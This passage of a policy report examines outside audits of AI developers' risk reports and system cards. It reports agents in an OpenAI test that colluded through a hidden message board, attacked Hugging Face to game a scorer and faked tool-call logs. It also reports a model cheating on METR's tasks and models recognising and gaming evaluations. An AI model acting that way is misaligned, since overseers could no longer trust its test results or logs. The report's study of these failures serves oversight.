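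One missing answer out of 16 makes little difference to the risk, but METR repeated the mistake even though it had seen the unredacted sabotage report in March and asked more than two dozen questions. Someone who compared the summary with the 16 original responses and the follow-up messages would probably have caught it immediately. Even in May, METR received only summaries of the follow-up messages.

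METR's more serious objection was that the lowest probability employees could choose in the survey was "<50%", so even if they all chose it, the survey could not show that the chance was small. METR also pointed out that people are often poor judges of how AI affects their work, and that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

METR concluded that the risk was very low but that Anthropic's report did not establish this. It based its judgment of the risk on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. An opinion on a system card has to distinguish whether the risk is low from whether the developer's evidence shows that it is. An auditor asked only the second question would have had to report that Anthropic's evidence did not support its conclusion, however safe the model seemed.

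METR (2026) published two versions of this review. One covers the report as METR received it, and the other allows for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. METR recommends that readers use the original. Each version has an appendix listing the differences, so readers can see what the outside check changed.

### Who could stop a review

Under their confidentiality agreement, Anthropic had the right to read METR's 2025 review before publication, and it made no changes. For both 2026 reviews, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. It allowed METR to disclose throughout that each review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if one went unpublished. In March, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6. It did not have to make any such change in May. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions,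 not a general veto.

A company that dislikes its SOC 2 report can also decide not to show it to customers, but customers expect to see one and will ask why it is missing. Few readers yet expect an outside review of an AI risk report.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now requires outside review in certain circumstances, by experts who have no major conflicts of interest and who see a report with few or no redactions. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, the power to request a review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has separate rules on selecting reviewers, when they get access and to what, and what they must cover.

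Giving the Trust a say over the reviewers is an improvement, since the managers who wrote the report can no longer choose them entirely freely. But the Trust might not request a review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the Trust had not requested one for the August report and recommends that it do so next time.

### METR's own assessment of four companies

METR also assessed the danger of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR wrote this report itself instead of commenting on a company's. In a summary of the work, METR (2026) says that it tested internal models, could read their chains of thought, and saw non-public evidence about how the companies control their agents. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its confidential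 evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the public report.

Those are better terms than Anthropic's veto. They also show that competing developers will sometimes accept the same outside assessor, which would make their documents easier to compare. But METR was studying what agents might do inside these companies, so readers can't learn from its report whether any of the four had described its models accurately.

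### Investigating the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents try to exploit known flaws in software. Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages through a shared software repository. They looked for ways to cheat the automatic scorer and attacked the AI company Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents joined this message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

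Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices, over three visits. OpenAI paid no fee but provided free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate. The investigators spoke in some depth to nine researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They could not query the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to ask for data.

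METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents did and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI chose the dates to be covered, 26 June to 13 July. METR did not examine the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, or OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies.

An auditor would recognize some of METR's methods. For the first two visits, METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. It reported this limitation, and OpenAI supplied a much larger set for the third visit. METR then drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. From this, it estimated that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This tests for missing records, as does comparing Fellside's published run with the full list of computing jobs.

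The records were not fully reliable. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent faked a tool call, so the log recorded a different command from the one the agent ran. All the fakes that METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out fakes that were harder to spot. An auditor of an AI developer would also have to consider whether the model had altered the evidence, in addition to the accountant's usual worry that managers might have done so.

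METR relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts because many were millions of tokens long and its three reviewers could not have read them in six days without such help. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no deliberate lies in the model's analysis but found several mistakes, including an early chart that omitted a large amount of data. The reviewers also had to accept many summaries that they could not check against the transcripts.

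OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the work. For example, it limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. METR stated that, except where the report noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR stands by its findings, but disclosed that it had considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

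OpenAI published its own account of the incident, drawing partly on METR's work. METR did not see that account before publication and had not agreed to check it. OpenAI had also described the incident at the Black Hat security conference, in a presentation that covered a longer period than METR's report. The presentation disclosed that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May and that they continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July. OpenAI is the only source for most of this. Agreement between the two accounts is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR used OpenAI's data and OpenAI used METR's findings.

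According to The Decoder, METR had earlier said that in a full investigation, investigators should try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. The six days at OpenAI included neither task.

### How much each review takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of AI developers. At higher levels, auditors gather more evidence themselves and rely less on what the company tells them. The costs below are rough estimates, and the dates are what Brundage and colleagues expected in January 2026.

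| Level | Main evidence | What the auditor still takes on trust | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months of tests, with some confidential documents | Most of what the company says | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Several months of work, including interviews, logs and a rerun of some of the company's tests | That the sample is representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
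| AAL-3 | Several years of monitoring, with full access to models, records and staff | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks on hardware and logs, with unannounced inspections | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

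Brundage and colleagues say current practice reaches AAL-1 at most, because even the best outside reviews are short, focus on particular models and depend heavily on what the company says. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They acknowledge that some professions would not call an AAL-1 review an audit.

AAL-1 and AAL-2 mainly help find mistakes. To detect deliberate deception, an auditor would need to know about every important training run, including any the company kept secret. The auditor would therefore have to account for how the company used all its computing power, which is technically difficult. AAL-3 would also require automatic monitoring for changes to the company's systems, and auditors paid by someone other than the company. AAL-4 adds hardware that can prove what it computed, but trials of enclaves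 so far have involved systems much smaller than a developer's whole computing network. The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that large investments would begin soon.

An opinion on a system card would probably need evidence at about AAL-2. At that level, an auditor reproduces some of the developer's tests, confirms that the audited model is the one the public uses, and can detect results the developer chose because they were flattering. Fellside's auditor did much the same. AAL-3 would give more confidence, but reasonable assurance does not require certainty.

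Brundage and colleagues rate METR's October 2025 review as one of the first AAL-1 audits. Three of the paper's authors work at METR, which is a possible conflict of interest, but AAL-1 is the lowest level, so the rating does little to favour METR. The other ratings in this table are this report's own judgement.

| Work | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Most outside tests in system cards | Below AAL-1 | The evaluator sees little beyond the model's replies. |
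| METR's October 2025 review | AAL-1 (the authors' placing) | METR read confidential documents but relied largely on Anthropic's answers. |
| METR's March and May 2026 reviews | AAL-1 | METR had similar access and does not describe rerunning Anthropic's own tests. |
| METR's assessment of four companies | AAL-1, with some features of AAL-2 | METR tested internal models and examined the companies' controls, but over about a month. |
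| METR's Hugging Face investigation | AAL-1 overall, closer to AAL-2 on the agreed questions | METR worked from original records and tested whether they were complete, but for only six days and within a narrow scope. |

The scale does not separately rate the accuracy of a document. METR could have studied Opus 4.6 at AAL-3 for a year without comparing the system card with the test logs.

### Checking whether a company followed its own policy

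A reviewer could instead ask whether a company has done what its safety framework requires. GovAI, a research group that studies AI policy, has an interest in this question, and several of its researchers contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI welcomes Anthropic's risk reports but observes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

A compliance review would address part of that problem. According to Brundage and colleagues, auditors at AAL-2 would read release checklists, decision records and logs of staff concerns. They would also interview people in different departments to check whether the company makes decisions as its policy describes. The auditors might conclude, for example, that the company "followed" its release procedure for a particular model.

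METR's reviews of Anthropic touched on compliance only briefly. In 2025, METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of breaches of its policy relating to sabotage. METR accepted that answer and, as far as its account shows, did not examine the reporting system.

Compliance is often easier to audit than risk, because a policy may require a specific test or approval by a set date. But a company can complete every required test and then misreport a score, or break its policy and say so in the card. A compliance review would overlap with an opinion on the card mainly where the developer claims to have followed its policy.

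### Evaluators who work inside the company

Some outside evaluators have begun working inside developers. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a podcast episode about METR's assessment of the four companies, describes someone who spent three weeks embedded at Anthropic looking for weaknesses. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

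Having an evaluator work inside the company would solve some of the problems METR met. The evaluator could watch a test as it happened, notice an abandoned run and ask about it the same day. This kind of access can matter a lot. METR visited OpenAI three times and substantially revised its report each time it returned and saw more data.

How much the public learned would depend on the contract. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for full editorial control and public disclosure of the evaluator's access, which is more than METR had in its 2026 reviews of Anthropic or its work at OpenAI. The contract would also have to require the evaluator to compare the system card with the company's records. Otherwise, an evaluator could spend months at a developer studying how its models behave without reading the card before publication.

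## What is an opinion worth if the tests themselves are weak?

An auditor with full access to a developer's records could confirm that a system card reports every test correctly, and the tests might still reveal little about how dangerous the model is. This objection is more serious than any practical difficulty with access or cost, because it applies even when the developer is honest and the auditor makes no mistakes. Researchers discuss it as a problem of "construct validity", which a test has if its score measures the ability or behaviour that people use it to judge.

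*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report a benchmark result as if it were the ability itself. If a developer states that its model solved 81% of a set of coding problems, an auditor can check that figure against the logs. But the logs aren't enough to determine whether the model can do most of a programmer's work, as the developer might go on to claim.

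### Tests that mark correct answers wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 faults from open-source projects. A model reads a description of each fault and changes the code, and automatic tests that the model cannot see check whether the fix works. OpenAI chose the 500 in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, each reviewed by three engineers. AI developers then widely reported scores on the benchmark when they released new models.

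OpenAI has since stopped using SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in at least 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. For example, one test looked for a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

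Those 82 problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones could have scored at most 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, close to that limit. OpenAI also found that models from three developers had seen some of the problems or solutions in training, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The final percentage does not show how much the unfair tests lowered a model's score or how much the training data raised it.

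An auditor who traced the 80.9% to its logs and reran the test would have found nothing wrong, because the flaws were in the answer key the developer and auditor shared. Engineers needed more than 800 separate reviews to find them, and those reviews covered about a quarter of one benchmark. No auditor could do that for every test in a 200-page card.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. In July, it estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks had tests that passed incomplete fixes. OpenAI acknowledges that such flaws can distort a safety case (a developer's argument that a model is safe enough to use), because the company relies on test results for decisions under its safety framework.

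Weak tests are common among published benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 of them and found a weakness affecting validity in nearly every paper. Only about half of the papers discussed validity. The review focused on academic research and may have missed benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it is weaker evidence about the private tests of weapons knowledge or sabotage in a system card. Outsiders are even less likely to find the flaws in these private tests.

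### Three answers from one set of attempts

Even when the tasks are sound, the result can depend on how the tester scores them. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks, the longest of which take a person about a day.

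METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

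| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Removed from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Transformer points out that under the usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The most generous rule would put it far ahead of both. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

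Suppose a developer printed "11.3 hours" in a card and said it followed METR's usual scoring rule. An auditor would have to accept the figure as accurate. But a model gets no credit under that rule for breaking into the test environment, which is a fairly worrying ability, so the conventional figure could be the most falsely reassuring one. Counting every cheat as a success would be no better, because a model that copies an answer has not shown that it can do the work.

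METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This seems reasonable, but a reader who assumed that METR based its conclusion on the time horizon would be mistaken, even if the card reported the time horizon accurately.

### Models that recognise a test

A third weakness is that a model may act differently when it is being tested. Developers test whether a model refuses harmful requests or obeys its overseers because they want to know how it will act in ordinary use, and the tests show this only if the model acts the same way in both settings.

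Leading models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to classify transcripts as one or the other. All did much better than chance, and the newest model from each of the three large American developers in the study did better than its predecessors. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies linking this recognition to more refusals and inflated safety scores, and experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the size and direction of these effects vary between models, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct for them.

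*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. Evaluators may get less warning from later models. The UK AI Security Institute found that, when asked afterwards, a newer Claude model recognised tests more often than its predecessor, but it mentioned them less often unprompted.

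Rerunning a test does not help an auditor when the test itself is weak. In the invented example of Fellside, the auditor reran the developer's test of harmful requests to check the reported 98% refusal rate. If the model refused partly because it recognised a test, it would probably recognise the rerun too, and the auditor would confirm a figure that did not apply when the public used the model.

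An auditor could instead examine ordinary traffic. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, recommends sampling a model's behavior when it does not detect that it is being observed, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the research group Transluce, replies that random samples do not reveal new problems before they happen. Steinhardt is surely right about the rarest and worst cases. Sampling real conversations would be a good way to check a refusal rate, but it would reveal little about how a model would behave when given an opportunity it has not had before.

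### How long an opinion stays true

Even a good test describes only the model and settings the developer used on a particular day, and developers keep changing both. Anthropic, for example, replaced one of Fable 5's safeguards within two days of release. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

The tests also change. When METR (2026) expanded its time-horizon suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January, its estimates for the same models changed, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. Two accurate cards that cite time horizons from different versions of the suite could therefore mislead a customer who compares them.

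An auditor could deal with change in several ways.

| Approach | What a reader gets | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion on a named version at one date | A clear statement about one text and one model | Relatively little work, but the reader has to find out whether the product has changed |
| Report on a period | Evidence that safeguards worked over several months | More testing, and a report that arrives after the period ends |
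| Opinion with expiry conditions | A warning when a change makes the opinion out of date | The developer must report changes promptly, and someone must decide which ones matter |
| Continuous checks | The fastest warning that something has changed | Permanent access to the developer's systems, and probably several million dollars a year |

A period report suits a slowly changing payroll service better than a frontier model. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 69 days later. If an auditor had examined Fable 5.1's safeguards from September to November and taken the usual 30 to 45 days to finish the report, customers would have received it around the new year. By then, they could have been using Fable 5.2 for more than seven weeks. The report might still show whether Anthropic generally operates its safeguards as it describes them.

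Under the expiry conditions proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing*, each certification would name the model version, the safety settings and the way the company provides the model to users. A material change would automatically suspend or downgrade the certification until an auditor had reviewed it. But nobody has agreed on how large a change in a model's abilities should count as material. If every change counted, an opinion might lapse every week and readers would learn to ignore the warnings. A developer allowed to decide which changes count could classify an awkward one as routine.

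*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends matching the method to the speed of change: yearly or half-yearly reviews of a company's governance, new reviews after major releases and incidents, and automatic monitoring of settings that change constantly. For a system card alone, it would probably be enough to give an opinion on a named version and list a few conditions under which the opinion expires. The developer's systems could easily compare the released model's hash and safeguard settings with the audited ones every day. These checks would detect a replaced classifier but not a new jailbreak, which can make an unchanged safeguard much less effective overnight.

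### What readers take a clean opinion to mean

Since at least the 1970s, readers have expected more from an audit than auditors believe it provides, which researchers call the expectation gap. The obvious danger for a system card is that people will take a clean opinion to mean that the model is safe.

Some of the gap may be the profession's fault. In a review of the research, Quick distinguishes between duties that the public could reasonably expect of auditors but the rules do not require, and duties that auditors already have but seem to perform badly. An auditor cannot guarantee that nobody will ever misuse a model, but it is much more reasonable to expect one to notice that a well-known benchmark has a faulty answer key.

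In *Managing Expectations* (2025), Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues tested how readers respond to different levels of assurance. They showed a fictional company's statement about its water use to 110 experienced auditors and to 117 MBA students standing in for ordinary investors. Some participants saw an auditor's report offering reasonable assurance, and the rest saw one offering limited assurance. All then rated their confidence that the statement was fair, accurate and complete.

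The students had less confidence in the statement when it came with limited assurance, but they still trusted it more than the auditors did. With reasonable assurance, the difference between the two groups disappeared. The limited-assurance report stated that the work was substantially narrower than a full examination and that the auditor was not giving an opinion. Participants also had to answer questions about the report correctly before they could continue, so carelessness does not explain the result.

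These results lend some support to Ceres's criticism, quoted by Bhaskar and colleagues, that limited assurance "may convey a false sense of comfort". A developer that bought a limited review of its card might get much of the public credit for a full examination while paying for less work. The study also suggests a partial remedy of offering only reasonable assurance on documents for the general public. But participants rated their confidence in the statement, not how well the company managed its water, so the experiment does not show how often readers would take an accurate card as proof of a safe model.

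An accurate opinion on a system card full of weak tests could leave the public with more misplaced confidence than no opinion at all. People who would otherwise be suspicious of a developer's claims may relax when they see an accounting firm's name, even if the firm checked only that the developer had copied its scores correctly. Krywko notes that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit of a frontier developer involves, so readers also have no easy way to tell a demanding audit from a superficial one.

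### Excluding safety from the opinion

The simplest reply is to tell readers what the opinion leaves out. An auditor could include a statement such as "We express no opinion on whether these tests measure dangerous abilities or on whether the model is safe." This answers the complaint that auditors would be claiming to know something they do not. METR gave a similar warning about its work on GPT-5.6 Sol. It told the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information.

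Research on financial audits gives little reason to expect such a sentence to solve the problem by itself. *The ISA 700 Auditor's Report and the Audit Expectation Gap* (Gold, Gronewold and Pott, 2012) reports an experiment in which German auditors and users of accounts read either a bare opinion or a longer report that explained auditors' and managers' responsibilities. It found strong evidence of a persistent expectation gap over the auditor's responsibilities. *The effect of disclosing key audit matters and accounting standard precision* (Coram and Wang, 2020) tested whether describing the issues that mattered most in the audit helps, and found that this disclosure alone did not affect the gap.

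Bhaskar and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in financial auditing has narrowed as investors have come to understand audits better. Readers of AI audits might learn in the same way, though they would misunderstand the early opinions most. Many people will also see the opinion as a badge or a line in a press release, without the disclaimer. An auditor could reduce this risk by forbidding the developer to quote the conclusion without the exclusion, but could not control how journalists or customers repeated it.

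### Making the card disclose each test's limits

The published criteria could require the developer to explain what each test cannot show. The draft criteria earlier in this report require this for weaknesses that staff or outside testers have recorded, and STREAM recommends that developers state which scores would count as evidence. The auditor would then treat an unstated limit as an omission, even if the reported score was correct.

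This answers much of the objection for known problems. After February 2026, a developer that reported SWE-bench Verified would have to mention the faulty tests. A developer that cited GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon would have to give all three figures, or at least explain how much the result depended on the scoring rule. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of test recognition was measured. The UK institute's finding shows how a developer could mislead readers by truthfully reporting that its model seldom mentioned being tested, while omitting that it recognised tests far more often when asked.

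Testing time is another limit that a developer could easily disclose. NPR reports that SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days to evaluate Astra before release, but SecureBio received four. The AEF-1 standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A customer who read only that outside experts had tested the model would imagine a more thorough evaluation.

Disclosure does nothing about flaws that nobody has found. SWE-bench Verified was in use for about eighteen months before OpenAI published its audit, during which a developer could have disclosed every limit it knew of and still presented a misleading score. Criteria could reduce the delay by requiring the developer to state who reviewed the answer key for its most important tests, whether anyone read the transcripts of suspicious successes, and what they found. A developer that had done no such checks would have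 to say so in the card. Long lists of limits are also a problem, because a reader given forty pages of warnings may miss the one that reverses the card's conclusion.

### Why an accurate record still matters

An opinion is also worth having because nobody can judge a test without a true account of it. METR could produce three time horizons only because it had the attempts and could see which ones involved cheating. OpenAI found the bad tests by studying where models had failed. Someone who had only the final percentages, or a false account of how the developer ran the test, could have done neither. An accurate card would also let critics argue about what the evidence means instead of wondering whether the developer made it up.

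Weak tests still have some value. In NPR's report, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to draw conclusions from tests beyond the specific settings in which they were run, but he thinks they provide fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to pursue some long-term goal. Conrad Stosz of Transluce considers evaluations among the industry's best evidence on safety. If developers are going to base decisions on this evidence anyway, it is better for the public record of it to be correct.

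An accurate record is therefore useful, but that does not make it sufficient or always worth the money. Outside evaluators can learn about a model by testing it themselves, whether or not its card is accurate, and an expert who spends a month matching scores to logs cannot spend that month designing a better test. Audits could even make the tests worse. A multiple-choice quiz is much easier to attest to than an open-ended search for dangerous behaviour, so a developer that wanted a clean opinion might prefer the quiz. To prevent this, the audit criteria would have to cover exploratory work as well as scores, even though that requires more judgment from the auditor.

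METR now recommends evidence that depends less on staged tests. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining a developer's internal incidents, whether its agents could do serious harm without anyone noticing, and how much AI is speeding up its research. An auditor could check many of the underlying facts, such as whether an incident list matches the company's monitoring records. The incidents happen during real work, so there is less reason to worry that a model was behaving well for an examiner. But a short list might only mean that the model had become better at avoiding detection. For this reason, METR said it might become more worried about GPT-5.6 Sol's successors if they showed much less misbehaviour.

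## Who is qualified and independent enough to give the opinion?

An auditor of a system card must know how AI tests go wrong and be free to report findings the developer would rather not disclose. This expertise and independence are hard to find in one organisation. Many of the people who know most about testing models work for small groups with close ties to the developers. Accounting firms have licences, ethics rules and large staffs, but little experience of judging whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

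### Four kinds of candidate

| | Technical skill | Professional duties | Size | Liability | Ties to developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firms | Strong on records, controls and sampling; weak on dangerous-capability tests | Licences, attestation standards and an ethics code | Hundreds of thousands of staff in the largest networks | Clients, and sometimes readers, can sue | Fees, consulting work, use of the developers' products |
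| Specialist evaluators | Strong on model behaviour and test design | Mostly their contracts and their own policies | Small | Largely untested, with few assets to pay a claim | Access, free use of models, friendships, staff who change sides |
| Certification bodies | Strong on management systems; variable on models | Accreditation rules on competence and impartiality | Small to large | Mostly under contract | Fees |
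| Government institutes | Strong, with access to secret knowledge about weapons | Public law and civil service rules | Limited by budgets and recruitment | Usually hard to sue | Often reliant on voluntary access |

Accountants have the most to lose from a careless opinion. A partner who signs one can lose their licence and be sued, while METR would mainly lose its reputation. That risk gives METR a real incentive to be careful, but damage to its reputation would not compensate a customer who relied on a bad report.

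The specialists can do work that ordinary accounting teams cannot. Four of them signed agreements in November to work inside OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. None of these tasks is to compare a system card with the company's records, though people who can do them could probably learn to trace a score to its logs.

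Size is a bigger problem for them. Six METR employees now have offices, hardware and internal access at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. He is probably right about auditing an entire company. Six people could examine one system card, but would struggle if a new 200-page card appeared every two or three months.

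Commercial firms could supply the missing staff. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will do work such as model evaluations and adversarial testing.

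Government institutes are well placed to judge redactions, because they can compare a redacted passage with classified information about weapons. They are a less obvious choice to sign a public opinion, because a government that wants its AI industry to grow, or fears a foreign rival, has an interest in the result.

### How an accountant can use a specialist

The partner who signs an attestation report doesn't have to be an expert in every part of the subject. The firm can use a specialist's work if it takes certain steps, which would look like this in the invented audit of Fellside:

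1. The firm checks the specialist's competence, capabilities and objectivity. It might ask a chemist about earlier work on toxic compounds and about any past employment at Fellside.
2. The two agree on the task, such as grading 150 transcripts without seeing Fellside's grades.
3. The partner learns enough about the field to question the work.
4. The firm examines the specialist's data, assumptions and findings, and looks for conflicts with the other evidence.

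The accountant is still responsible for the opinion, so if the chemist misses a dangerous answer, the firm can't defend itself to readers by saying that it hired a chemist.

It also matters who hired the specialist. An evaluator working for the auditor takes instructions from and reports to the auditor. If Fellside hires the same evaluator, the report is the company's evidence, and the auditor has to ask whether Fellside limited the scope or edited the text. Evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic currently have their agreements with the developer, so an auditor could not simply adopt their results.

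Objectivity is a looser test than independence. The AICPA's ethics code has long excluded outside specialists from the "attest engagement team", whose members must meet its independence rules. A revised definition of the team, with clearer exclusions, will apply to engagements beginning on or after 15 December 2026, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *PEEC adopts revised definition of attest engagement team*. The Center for Audit Quality (2026) reports that Britain's audit regulator has also consulted on clearer duties for auditors who assess an outside expert's competence and objectivity. An accounting firm with no link to Fellside might therefore rely heavily on an evaluator who does not meet the independence rules for its own team. The firm could prevent this by requiring the evaluator, by contract, to meet those rules.

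A joint team for Fellside might consist of three accountants, three evaluators and two chemists. The accountants would get the full list of computing jobs, choose the samples, read the minutes and keep the evidence file. The evaluators would rerun the test, check the automatic grader and inspect the test code, where they would have a good chance of finding the extra sentence that instructed Tarn 2 to refuse dangerous requests. A government institute could review any passage too sensitive for the rest of the team.

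The team would need a rule for disagreements. If the evaluators think that leaving out the extra sentence is a material omission and the partner disagrees, the partner has to decide, because the partner signs the report. But before overruling the evaluators, the firm should consult another specialist and record its reasons. The accounting firm would also bear most of the legal risk, which could tempt it to steer the team towards easy questions.

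Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that AI assurance needs both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, and that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of a system. She cites the AICPA and AIUC's joint offering as progress. Unlike that scheme, Fellside's team would produce a single opinion, with one party responsible for all of it.

### What independence means in the accounting rules

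The AICPA's independence rules apply to every attestation engagement, but most of the guidance was written with financial statements in mind. Mullins's *PEEC releases clarifying guidance on independence in SSAE engagements* describes revisions that took effect on 15 June 2026. They add examples for other kinds of attestation and replace the phrase "period covered by the financial statements" with "period covered by the attest report". NASBA's *Professional Standards Spotlight* (2026) says the new definition includes examples showing that the period varies between types of engagement. The revisions don't change how the AICPA intended the existing requirements to work.

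A former employee of the client can't join the audit team if the engagement covers any time when that person worked there. Fellside's classifier statement covers March to May, so an engineer who left Fellside in April could not help test it. An opinion on the card as it stood on 1 June might not trigger this rule, but if the engineer had written the tests, the firm would still have to exclude her because she would be judging her own work.

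Shares are the simplest case. A member of an audit team may not own any direct financial interest in the client, however small. Many of the best-qualified evaluators once worked for a developer, and *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that former staff usually have to wait before they can cash out their equity. A former AI researcher may therefore have to stay off the team for years, whereas an accountant can sell a few shares and join the next day. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. A rule limited to the evaluated company would still let someone with a large stake in OpenAI evaluate Anthropic, and that person might profit from an adverse opinion.

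Auditors also may not examine their own advice. An auditor can tell Fellside that a sentence is false and ask for a correction, but an auditor who designs Fellside's tests and then judges whether the card describes them fairly has a reason to overlook the tests' faults. The AICPA's *Tax Services Ethics Interpretation* (2026) lists this problem, called self-review, as a threat to independence. It also lists advocacy, which means promoting a client's interests so strongly that the accountant loses objectivity.

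Two of OpenAI's new assessors could face this problem if they later gave an opinion on a card. Transluce is looking for ways to improve OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire helps to debug models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish its findings. Both jobs are closer to advice than to an audit. Accounting firms have the same problem on a larger scale. KPMG would have to be careful about selling the same developer both a risk assessment and an attestation. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

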